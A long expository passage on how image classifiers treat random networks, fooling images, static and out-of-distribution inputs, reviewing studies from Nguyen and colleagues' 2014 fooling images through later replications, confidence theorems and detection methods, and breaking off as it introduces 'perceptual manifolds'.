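A random network does little harm because it preserves similarity. Amid and colleagues found that it can also help. Readouts on random networks of every design they tried beat a linear classifier on the original pixels. Random weighted sums without any ReLU only matched the pixels, and adding more of them did not help. This is expected, because any number of weighted sums of 3,072 pixel values contains no more information than the values themselves.

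The improvement comes from ReLU's nonlinearity. When pixel values are centred on zero, a picture of a dark horse on pale ground and its photographic negative have opposite values. Any weighted sum that is high for one is therefore equally far below zero for the other, so no single template can match both. But if one ReLU unit receives the sum s and another receives −s, adding their outputs gives the size of s without its sign, which is high for both pictures. A random network contains many units that can be combined in roughly this way, and the readout learns which combinations are useful.

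The design of the network also matters. Amid and colleagues got their best results with the small convolutional network, and making networks deeper did not help. Baek and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which one layer of random convolutional filters was nearly as useful for classifying photographs as trained filters. Small filters respond to local patterns such as edges, and pooling makes the response depend less on exactly where the pattern is. Both help with recognising objects, and neither depends on the particular weights.

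In these experiments the category "horse" comes from the labels, which the readout learns, so the results don't show that the random network itself has the category. A photograph stored on a disk also contains the information that it shows a horse, since a person or a trained network can recover it, but nobody would say the disk has the concept. Somebody who wanted to separate animals facing left from animals facing right could train another readout on the same random numbers. Amid and colleagues note that the same random networks can serve for different datasets.

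The random network still differs from the disk, because a linear readout does better on the network's outputs than on the pixels. An untrained network can therefore make some useful categories easier to learn without already having any particular one.

### Comparisons with the brain

The same caution applies to reports that untrained networks resemble the brain. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner of Johns Hopkins University compared fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks. They left the weights random and made the last layer very wide, then fitted a linear map from each network's responses to activity recorded in the visual areas of monkeys and people viewing the same pictures.

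Convolutional networks gained far more from the extra width than the others. In a high-level visual area of the monkey brain, some of them did about as well as a trained AlexNet. In people, the best ones came close to the trained AlexNet in early visual areas, which respond to simple features such as edges, and reached about 70% of its performance in higher areas. Removing ReLU lowered the scores sharply and made extra width useless, as with the random sums of Amid and colleagues. Shuffling the pixels, so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a small patch, also lowered the scores.

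Wang and Ponce (2025), in their commentary on the study, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, write that structure alone can "help to explain" why networks and brains agree. That wording seems about right. The linear map had learned from brain recordings, so a high score means that the brain's responses can be recovered from the network's, not that the untrained network sorts pictures as people do. The Johns Hopkins group also trained a linear readout to name scenes from their best untrained network, and it did far worse than a readout from a trained AlexNet. A network can therefore predict brain activity quite well and still be a poor basis for naming what is in a picture.

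Researchers can also fit a network's design to the brain. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional designs whose random-weight networks match brain recordings. The selected networks matched the recordings better than trained classifiers did. Their weights were untrained, but the search used brain data to choose among designs, much as deleting connections uses a task to choose among circuits.

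Training seems to matter most for the parts of vision closest to naming objects. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) followed the image model DINOv3 through training and found that the features it acquired last matched the areas of human cortex that expand most during development. But trained units match the brain's only partly. Dipani and Ratan Murty found that responses in the human face area were nearly identical from person to person, with a correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise, while the face-selective units of the best trained network fell 0.32 short of the human level. Janini and Cichy, using a different set of pictures, judged the match more favorably, with an average correlation of 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes. The two groups disagree about trained networks, but neither found robust face units in untrained ones.

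### Readable features in random language models

With faces, researchers choose the category first and then look for units that fit it. They can also use a sparse autoencoder to find features in the network's activity first, then work out which categories those features match. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. If a feature is active mainly on words about the sea, for example, a researcher might conclude that the network represents the sea.

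Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this method gives different results for networks that have learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A second language model read passages on which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. It then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. A good description scores well above chance.

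For the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for small models, and Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. But in many of their settings, a high score was not evidence that the features came from training.

In a random model, each token (a word or part of a word) has a fixed list of numbers, so the same word always enters the network in the same form. As a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced its lists with fresh noise each time a word occurred. The scores fell almost to chance. Together with the random model's results, this indicates that the readable features depended on consistent input and did not require trained weights.

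The features in the random models were also narrower. Most were active on one token or a handful, whereas features in the trained models' later layers were spread over more tokens, as one would expect of more abstract categories. A feature scores well if its description is accurate, and "active on the word *river*" may be accurate. But the writers of the text used "river" consistently and the reader knows what a river is, so the random network only had to keep that word distinguishable from others.

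Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations for the structure they found. Language may already consist of many features that are each rarely present, and random layers may preserve this arrangement. Alternatively, random layers may strengthen this arrangement or even create it. Heap and colleagues used small artificial examples to show that both explanations are plausible, but did not decide between them.

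The first explanation fits a result from chess. Heap and colleagues cite a study of game records in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Language has a separate word for many of the things people care about, but chess has no single symbol for a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, so a network has to combine the positions of several pieces to find one. Recognising a horse in a photograph is more like finding a fork than spotting a word, because no pixel stands for a horse. That may be why random image networks retain enough information for a readout to learn from, while their individual units struggle with new pictures.

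## The fooling images of 2014

After training, a network's score for "horse" rises with whatever features helped to pick out the photographs that people had labelled "horse". A picture can have many of those features and still look nothing like a horse. In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues found many such pictures while evolving images to get high confidence from a classifier. They had hoped that people would recognise the results.

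"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" mainly used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, was trained on 60,000 small grey images from MNIST and misread fewer than 1% of test digits. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories, and its top label was wrong for about 43% of test photographs.

### Three ways to search

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to pictures and keeps the changes that raise a score, in this case the network's confidence in a label. Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which searches for pictures for all the labels at once. It stores the best picture so far for each label, copies one of them at random, alters the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy scores higher for any label than the picture stored for that label, the copy replaces it. An altered copy of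 the best "ship" can therefore become the best "horse".

The researchers tried two ways of encoding a picture. The first was a plain list of pixel values, 784 for a digit and 196,608 for an ImageNet picture. Each picture started as static. Each mutation altered about a tenth of the values at first, and this fraction halved every 1,000 generations. Because the values changed independently, the results still looked like static.

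The second encoding was a small pattern-making network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. Its units apply functions such as sine waves and bell curves. A bell curve applied to the horizontal position makes the picture symmetrical, because it gives equal values at equal distances left and right of the centre, and a sine wave applied to the vertical position gives stripes. Changing one weight can alter the whole picture in a coordinated way. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already used such networks to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often fitted the name the breeder had given the picture. The encoding could therefore produce pictures that both people and networks recognise.

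Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in a chosen label, instead of making random changes. They started from the average of the ImageNet photographs with a little noise added and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%.

### What the searches produced

Within 50 generations, every run with pixel-by-pixel encoding found unrecognisable pictures that the digit network classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. Patterned pictures reached the same confidence after only a few generations.

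On ImageNet, pixel-by-pixel search reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, and the median across labels was 21.59%. The patterned pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real test photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly, so a typical patterned picture got about as much confidence as a correctly labelled photograph. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable pictures with 99.99% confidence.

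The patterned search did worst on dogs and cats, which have many separate labels in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network had seen more of these animals and so was harder to fool. Their other, simpler suggestion is that softmax divides confidence among similar labels. If a pattern suits ten breeds of spaniel equally well, none of them can get more than 10%.

### Was fooling static really rare?

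These results suggest that static with a confident ImageNet label is rare, but the low median is also partly due to the search method. On the published schedule, a mutation after 14,000 generations would change only about one of the 196,608 values on average, and by the end more than nine in ten copies would be identical to their parents.

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment with the original number of tries and then with many more. They also tested ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, which processes a picture as a grid of patches. The table gives each network's median confidence across the 1,000 labels and the number of tries per label.

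| Network | Patterned, 2,000 tries | Patterned, 50,000 tries | Pixel by pixel, 8,000 tries | Pixel by pixel, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 99.2% | 25.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 81.8% | 28.7% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

With the original number of tries, the AlexNet figures are close to those from 2014. With about six times as many tries, pixel-by-pixel search did as well as the patterned search on AlexNet. On the transformer, pixel-by-pixel search did better even with the original number, so the advantage of patterns in 2014 does not hold for all image classifiers.

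Gupta and colleagues also devised a simpler search, which starts from a black picture, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the confidence in the target label rises. After 50,000 tries, the median confidence was between 97% and 99.6% on the three networks, with less than 4% of the pixels changed. The pictures are mostly black with scattered dots, and people recognise nothing in them.

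A quick search doesn't establish their conclusion that confident solutions are abundant in noise. Someone who guesses a 1,000-digit number one digit at a time, and learns after each guess whether that digit is right, will finish within 10,000 guesses, even though a random 1,000-digit number would match with a probability of one in 10 to the power 1,000. A search that keeps every improvement can reach extremely rare pictures in the same way. The new results show that static with nearly any chosen label exists for AlexNet and is easy to find.

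Fooling a network with fewer labels takes even less searching. Goodfellow and colleagues called the evolutionary search "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they started with a square of random static and took a single gradient step towards a chosen label. Averaged over the ten labels, this gave at least 50% confidence in the chosen label about three times in four. The success rate was lowest for "airplane", at about one in four.

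### Traces of the class in the pictures

Many patterned fooling images contain a feature typical of their class. One labelled "baseball" has red stitching on white, one labelled "starfish" combines the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, and one labelled "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digit images, those labelled "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those labelled "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

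These descriptions come from people who knew the labels, and people can find a theme in almost anything. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* mentions an experiment in which volunteers found themes such as "related to motel service" in random lists of words. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* describes a dispute over whether people can guess the labels of fooling images.

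Some of the evidence doesn't depend on people judging whether a picture resembles its label. Within a run, one type of picture got high confidence for three kinds of lizard, and a different type for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. If the search had exploited unrelated quirks of the network for each label, we wouldn't expect related labels to share a type of picture. Another run produced different types of picture for the same two groups, so each class has several features that a search can exploit.

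Nguyen and colleagues also erased some of the repeated elements in patterned pictures by hand. In many cases the network's confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had been adding to it. A network that checked the layout of a whole fox should lose confidence when more ears appear, because real photographs rarely show several pairs of fox ears. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn an object's parts and textures rather than its overall structure.

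All of this concerns patterned pictures. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" says only that someone who knows the label of a static image might sometimes make out features of the class. Pixel-by-pixel search may sometimes produce a very faint image of a lion under the noise, but this remark is weak evidence that it does.

### Whether other networks agree

If a fooling image exploits a quirk of one network, other networks should label it differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with patterned pictures and two ImageNet networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. They evolved 1,000 pictures on each network and ran them through the other. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64% of the pictures, compared with 46% for digits.

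Initial guessing bias can't explain this agreement, because the search targeted all 1,000 labels, and a network that gave every picture the same label would have matched only about one in 1,000. The networks must have learned some of the same features.

The two networks agreed much less often at high confidence. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6% of the ImageNet pictures. When they agreed on a label, the network used in the search was nearly always more confident. The pictures therefore combined features that both networks responded to with details specific to the network used in the search. Agreement fell to between 17% and 21% for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, but this is still far above chance.

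In a further experiment, the search tried to raise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, the average had reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. An average that high requires at least 70% confidence from each network, so a single picture fooled all three for each of these labels, although two of the networks were closely related.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that different networks agree on such odd inputs because the networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. They tested the idea on slightly altered images of digits. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread a digit, the two gave the same wrong label 85% of the time. This supports the idea for slightly altered images, but it may not extend to patterned fooling images, which differ from photographs much more than the altered digits differ from the originals.

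Patterned fooling images therefore do quite well on the sharing test, at least when the networks are similar. These results are weak evidence about static labelled "horse", because the transfer tests didn't include any. A pattern with red stitching is more likely to contain something that several networks have learned than a picture made by a search that adjusted pixels one by one to suit a single network.

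### Training against the images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the digit network harder to fool by training it on fooling images. They added an eleventh class containing 6,000 patterned fooling images to the training set and trained a new network. They then evolved images to fool the new network, added 1,000 of them to the class, trained another network, and repeated the process. The fifteenth network's median confidence on new fooling images was still 99.15%, although the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set.

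On ImageNet the same approach seemed to work. After one round of training with 9,000 fooling images in an extra class, the network's median confidence in its labels for new patterned pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because patterned pictures are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

Neither result generalises safely. The digit result comes from a small network and simple grey shapes, which a pattern-making network can easily imitate. The ImageNet result comes from one round of retraining, tested against one kind of search. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable PicBreeder pictures in the fooling class, even though it had not been trained on pictures like them. It had learned the style of pattern-making networks, which would not help against static.

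Gupta and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Gupta's team retrained only the last layer of each network, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network, and most attacks still worked. On AlexNet, the median for patterned pictures fell only from 91% to 84%. One exception was pixel-by-pixel search on ResNet-50, which fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. On the same network, patterned pictures did slightly better than before, and the search from a black picture still reached 99.7% when it had three times as many tries.

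### What a classifier doesn't learn

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation rests on the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as AlexNet, learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given picture x. A generative model learns p(x, y), the probability that the picture and the label occur together. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the relation between them as

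p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

where p(x) is how likely the picture is to occur at all. A discriminative model learns only the second factor, so it can learn where horses give way to frogs without learning what range of pictures contains horses.

Suppose a single measurement separates the two animals. For horses it follows a bell curve centred on 5, and for frogs a bell curve centred on −5, both with a variance of 10. If the two are equally common, the correct probability of "horse" at a measurement of x is

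1 / (1 + exp(−x))

At a measurement of 5, which is typical for a horse, the probability of "horse" is 99.3%. At 50, it differs from 100% by about 2 parts in 10²². But a value of 50 is about 10⁴⁴ times less likely among horses than a value of 5, so nobody will photograph a horse with that measurement. An image with a value of 50 is still labeled "horse" because that value is even less likely among frogs.

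In this example, a discriminative and a generative model would both label the picture "horse" with near certainty, and both would be right if it had to be one or the other. But the generative model would also return a tiny p(x), which could give an engineer reason to discount the label. A search for high confidence naturally leads to extreme values like 50, because they lie far from the border with other classes and the score doesn't penalise them for being unlike any photograph.

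This explains how confidence can be high for images far from any photograph, but not why the searches so often end in noise. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) offers a tentative explanation for searches that use gradient ascent. In the first layer of the networks measured, filters for coarse edges had an average output about 17 times that of filters for the finest edges. Later layers may give the fine-edge filters larger weights to make use of both. A small change in fine detail would then move the score more than a similar change in coarse detail, so following the gradient would fill the picture with fine detail.

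### Would a generative model do better?

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues could not test whether generative models are harder to fool, because those models could not yet handle images as large as ImageNet's. Later tests have been discouraging. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues trained robust generative classifiers for digits, but the robustness broke down completely on CIFAR-10. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) reports a more favourable result, with a model that detected unfamiliar inputs without special training.

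The main difficulty is that a model's estimate of p(x) can be badly wrong. Kim (2026) notes in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* that generative models often give unfamiliar pictures unexpectedly high probabilities. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested whether models trained on photographs of celebrities could detect CIFAR-10 pictures, and found that better generative models were not reliably better at it. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to using raw pixels in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They got good results by estimating probabilities from a trained network's features instead.

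These failures are stronger evidence against the proposed fix than against the explanation. A classifier may be overconfident because it doesn't model p(x), even if adding a poor estimate of p(x) doesn't help.

### Searching among likely pictures

The formula also suggests keeping the classifier, getting a rough estimate of p(x) from another source, and searching for pictures that score high on both. According to the 2019 survey, searching for confidence alone amounts to treating all pictures as equally likely, and nearly all possible pictures look like static.

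Yosinski and colleagues used simple stand-ins for p(x), such as blurring the picture slightly between gradient steps and shrinking extreme pixel values. The resulting images looked little like photographs, but people could nearly always guess the class from a set of them. Some contained structures that spanned much of the picture. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that a classifier's weights encode the jaguar's spots and, to some extent, its four legs.

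Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, went further by searching only among pictures that a separate image-generating network could produce. The pictures looked almost real, with whole objects in plausible settings, and they contrasted this result with the 2014 idea that networks ignore overall structure. A fooling image therefore shows that certain features are enough for a label, but the network may have learned other things about the class too.

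A strong image generator can also add structure that the classifier has not learned. The group reported evidence that the overall structure did not come from the generator, but the 2019 survey lists this as a general risk of the method. With weaker constraints, a search for "bell pepper" often produces several pieces of pepper scattered across the picture. The survey does not settle whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper or whether adding more pieces is an easier way to raise the score.

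## Ordinary static and other inputs far from the training pictures

The fooling images of 2014 came from searches. Researchers test how a trained network labels unadjusted static by generating random pixels, running them through the network and recording the results.

### Labels and confidence on static

Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 squares of static to a network that reads handwritten digits. It assigned a digit to 98% of them with more than 50% confidence, and its average confidence in those labels was 93%. A simple linear classifier did the same for 60% of the squares, so this mistake doesn't require a deep network. But the static was harsher than anything a camera could produce. Each value came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and about two thirds of such values fall outside the normal pixel range of 0 to 1.

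Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, averaged the confidence over all their static, not only the confident cases. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, did the same with a milder noise. They started with random values and photographs whose pixels had been shuffled, then blurred these images and stretched them to the full range of brightness. CIFAR-100, in the last row of the table, is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 labels.

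| Network trained on | Static (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Blurred noise (Hein and colleagues) | Real test pictures (Hein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91% | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 83% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77% | 61% | 75% |

With 100 labels, an even spread would give each label 1%, so an average of 77% is very high. Yet the same network usually gave static lower confidence than real pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a random CIFAR-10 test photograph received higher confidence than a random square of static 97% of the time. For CIFAR-100 the figure was 88%.

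Larger and newer networks seem to do better. *In or Out?* (2023) describes tests of ImageNet networks on simple artificial pictures, with a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of real photographs. The detailed results cover a vision transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design. None of the three accepted any static in which every value was at its minimum or maximum, and each accepted at most about 2% of smooth noise pictures. One ConvNeXt accepted about 60% of pictures of horizontal stripes. A 99% confident label of "horse" on unaltered static is therefore more plausible from a small network with a short list of labels than from a large one with 1,000.

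A classifier with a short list of categories can still be confident about inputs that fit none of them. *Blind Denoiser Selection Without Noise Identification* (2026) describes a classifier that names the type of noise in a photograph from a list of four. Its average confidence was 93% on noise that fitted none of the four.

### Faint digits in the average

Networks trained on the same pictures can disagree about static. In the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, 45% of the confident labels were "5" and none were "8". Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, gave a million squares of static to another digit network, which labeled most of them "8". They suggest this is because an 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. The two groups used different networks and perhaps different static, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear, but training on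 digits doesn't seem to be enough to make a network label static "8".

Borji and Lin then averaged all the squares that had received the same label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as those digits, whereas every average would have been an even grey if the labels had not depended on the pictures. They also classified real test digits by matching each one to the closest of the ten averages. This was right 26% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

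On CIFAR-10 the averages looked nothing like the classes. Used as templates, they still classified 24% of real photographs correctly, not far below the 29% for averages of the training photographs. Whether people can recognise an average is therefore a poor guide to how much information it holds.

So a trained network's label passes the information test on ordinary static, and in a more interesting way than an untrained network's label does. The squares that an untrained network puts in one class share a pattern that matches some random weights, whereas the pattern a trained network picks out is related to the real objects. Someone who had only the static and the trained network's labels could build a classifier of photographs that was bad but better than chance.

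The pattern is so faint that random variation hides the digits in any one square. They began to show only with about 10,000 squares in all.

Borji and Lin gave a million squares of slightly structured noise to several networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-152 never used 564 of its 1,000 labels, and GoogLeNet gave every square the same label, so the label carried no information. The squares were much smaller than the pictures these networks were trained on, so larger squares might give a different result.

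### Why confidence grows with distance

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes almost certain of some label if its input is far enough from the training data. Multiplying every pixel value in a picture x by a growing number α moves the input along a straight line away from black, where every value is zero.

ReLU either passes a number on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Among inputs that switch the same units on and off, the whole network amounts to one weighted sum per label plus a constant. There are only finitely many such on-off patterns, and the inputs that share one form a convex region, which a straight line can't re-enter once it has left. From some point on, the line must therefore stay in a single region, where the score of label k is

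f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

Here v_k is the list of weights for label k in that region, and a_k is its constant. As α grows, the score of the label with the largest v_k · x exceeds the other scores by a margin that grows in proportion to α, so its softmax share tends to 1. The proof assumes that no two labels have identical weights in a region, and it covers almost every starting picture, except those that produce exact ties.

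The effect is easiest to see in a network without added constants, where multiplying the input by ten multiplies every score by ten. If two labels have scores of 1.0 and 0.5, softmax gives the first label 62%. Making the same pattern ten times stronger raises the scores to 10 and 5, and softmax then gives the first label 99.3%. Dividing the scores by a temperature doesn't help, because multiplying the input by a larger factor α cancels the division.

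The theorem doesn't show that ordinary static gets high confidence, because a real pixel can't be brighter than white. If values run from 0 to 1, a typical 32 by 32 square of static has length √(3,072/3) = 32, and pure white, the longest possible picture, has length √3,072, or about 55. No valid picture is therefore more than about 1.7 times as long as typical static. Hein and colleagues multiplied static until networks reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, and only 1.5 for one trained on digits.

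They also cut the multiplied values back to the permitted range, and nearly all the resulting pictures still got more than 95% confidence. But with a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so the pictures are valid but mostly white with coloured specks, unlike ordinary static.

An input can also be far from the training data because its content is unfamiliar, and then confidence often falls. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on rotated, blurred and noisy pictures, on sketches and on text. The predictions usually moved closer to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input as the inputs became less like the training data. With ten equally common labels, that guess gives each label a probability of 10%.

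Their explanation is that the later layers respond to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar picture contains less of those patterns, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's added constants dominate the output. Multiplying a picture's pixel values by ten has the opposite effect because it strengthens whatever patterns are there. That may be why the theorem and these experiments lead to different conclusions.

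There are exceptions, including one that involves static. As Kang and colleagues added speckled noise to photographs of people, a network that estimated age gave higher ages, moving away from the blind guess. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the network was responding to a real property of the noise that is a useful clue to age in ordinary faces.

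### Photographs fading into noise

People can still just make something out in some pictures that fall between a clear photograph and pure static. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on such pictures. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or bottle, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

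At a moderate level of random noise, people classified photographs correctly 46% of the time, while a network trained on clean colour photographs performed at chance. As the noise grew, people spread their answers more or less evenly over the categories, but ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, whatever the photograph showed. When the distortion instead scrambled the positions of a picture's waves of light and dark, ResNet-152 favoured "dog" and "bird".

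The even spread of people's answers doesn't prove that they perceived anything different in the noise. Someone who can't see an object may vary their guesses, whereas a network always returns its top label. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss, because people still recognised objects in pictures where the network could not.

Training on noisy photographs fixed this, but only for the type of noise used in training. A network trained on one type of random noise got about 80% right on that type, far better than people. Its accuracy fell to about chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, although the two types look much alike to a person. Broader training didn't help much either. When Geirhos and colleagues left out one of the two noises and trained on seven other kinds of distortion and ordinary colour photographs, accuracy on the omitted noise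 was only 11% to 14%.

### Training a network to reject noise

Engineers can try to reduce a network's misplaced confidence on noise by including noise in training and setting its target to an even spread over the labels. Hein and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Average confidence on their blurred noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten labels, and accuracy on photographs didn't suffer. But when they searched among pictures whose pixel values were all within 0.3 of the noise, they still found ones that the network classified with 98% confidence on average.

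A stronger version of the training searches for those nearby pictures at each step and includes them. That brought the 98% down to 11%. Under both versions, average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show unfamiliar objects, stayed at 76%.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that training with real pictures of other things, instead of noise, helped a CIFAR-10 network detect most kinds of unfamiliar object, though not handwritten digits. But it also lowered accuracy on distorted pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%. A network trained to give low confidence on anything unusual will also do so for a familiar object in unusual conditions, such as a horse in fog.

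The other option is to add a label for everything else. In the same work, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. *Drainage* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an extra output meant to absorb uncertain pictures. The pictures that activated it most often belonged to classes missing from the list.

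*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that one design of extra output class scores higher than all the ordinary labels far from the training data. This directly addresses the theorem of Hein and colleagues, but it has the same limit, because ordinary static may not be far enough from the training data for the guarantee to apply.

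Adding the label "none of these" does change the result of the error test, because static then has a correct answer and "horse" is a mistake. But "horse" becomes a mistake because people changed the list, and it would be one even if the network never used the new label.

The network's own category of horse would improve only if it excluded kinds of odd picture that were not in the training. The results with hamsters, salt-and-pepper noise and CIFAR-100 photographs suggest that it mostly doesn't exclude them. In these cases the network has learned an extra category, such as "blurred noise" or "cups and skyscrapers", which people have named "none of these". A category that really meant "anything else" would be hard to learn from examples, because its members have nothing in common except that they don't belong to the other categories.

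### Asking how likely the picture is

A generative model doesn't need examples of odd pictures, but it can rate unfamiliar ones as surprisingly likely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured how many bits it needed to encode each pixel value. Fewer bits mean the model rates a picture as likelier. Glow needed 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, a kind of picture it wasn't trained on. Over a picture's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the model rated a typical house number as about 2^3,300 times likelier than a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

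Static is the easy case for these models. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the same kind of model rated every square of static as less likely than CIFAR-10 photographs. Pictures of a single plain colour were the hard case, since the model rated them as likelier than a photograph about 98% of the time. Its estimates mostly tracked how simple a picture was. The correction they propose is

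S = (bits the model needs) − (bits an ordinary image compressor needs)

with a high S marking an unfamiliar picture. A plain square takes few bits under the model but even fewer under the compressor, so S picks it out. The corrected score separated both static and plain squares perfectly from CIFAR-10. It was much weaker on CIFAR-100 photographs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, offer another explanation, which a biased coin illustrates. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw that sequence would doubt it came from the coin. Typical sequences have about 600 heads, though each of them is less likely than all heads. A detector should therefore test whether a picture is typical rather than whether its probability is high.

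*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) applies a related idea. Its detector runs an image generator backwards to turn a picture into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like ordinary bell-curve static, as it should for familiar pictures. The method works poorly on plain backgrounds, even in CIFAR-10 photographs of the kind the generator was trained on.

Generative classifiers use these estimates to choose a label. They estimate how likely the picture would be under each label and pick the label that fits best. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they do better than discriminative classifiers when test photographs differ from training photographs in realistic ways. That result is about choosing the right label, and a generative classifier may still fail to decline when no label fits. It can give "horse" a probability close to 1 even when the picture is extremely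 unlikely under every label. To reject static, it would have to reject pictures with very low probabilities under every label, and it could then still wrongly accept plain squares and house numbers.

Some detectors instead measure how far a classifier's inner activity is from the activity that training photographs produce. *In or Out?* found that one of these detectors, among the best on real photographs, accepted every plain black, white and grey picture when paired with a ConvNeXt, although a simple confidence check rejected them all. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) compared 40 detection methods and found that most were worse at detecting an odd mark when it looked unlike the thing the classifier examines. On photographs of reddish skin lesions, for example, one method detected red ink much more reliably than black ink.

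A perfect detector of this kind, placed in front of the network, would block static, so nobody would see a square of noise labeled "horse". But it would not change the network, which would still give the same squares that label if someone removed the detector.

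## How many pictures a network would call a horse

Testing a network on static shows which labels it assigns most often to noise, and a search can find a picture that it gives almost any chosen label. Neither method maps the whole set of pictures that a network would call a horse. Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how widely such sets spread. They concluded that a network would call exponentially more pictures horses than people would, and that this is why small perturbations fool it.

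They use the name "perceptual manifold" for all the pictures that a network assigns to one class with high confidence. For CIFAR-10 they required at least 90%, so the perceptual manifold for "horse" contains every picture x with

p(horse | x) ≥ 0.9

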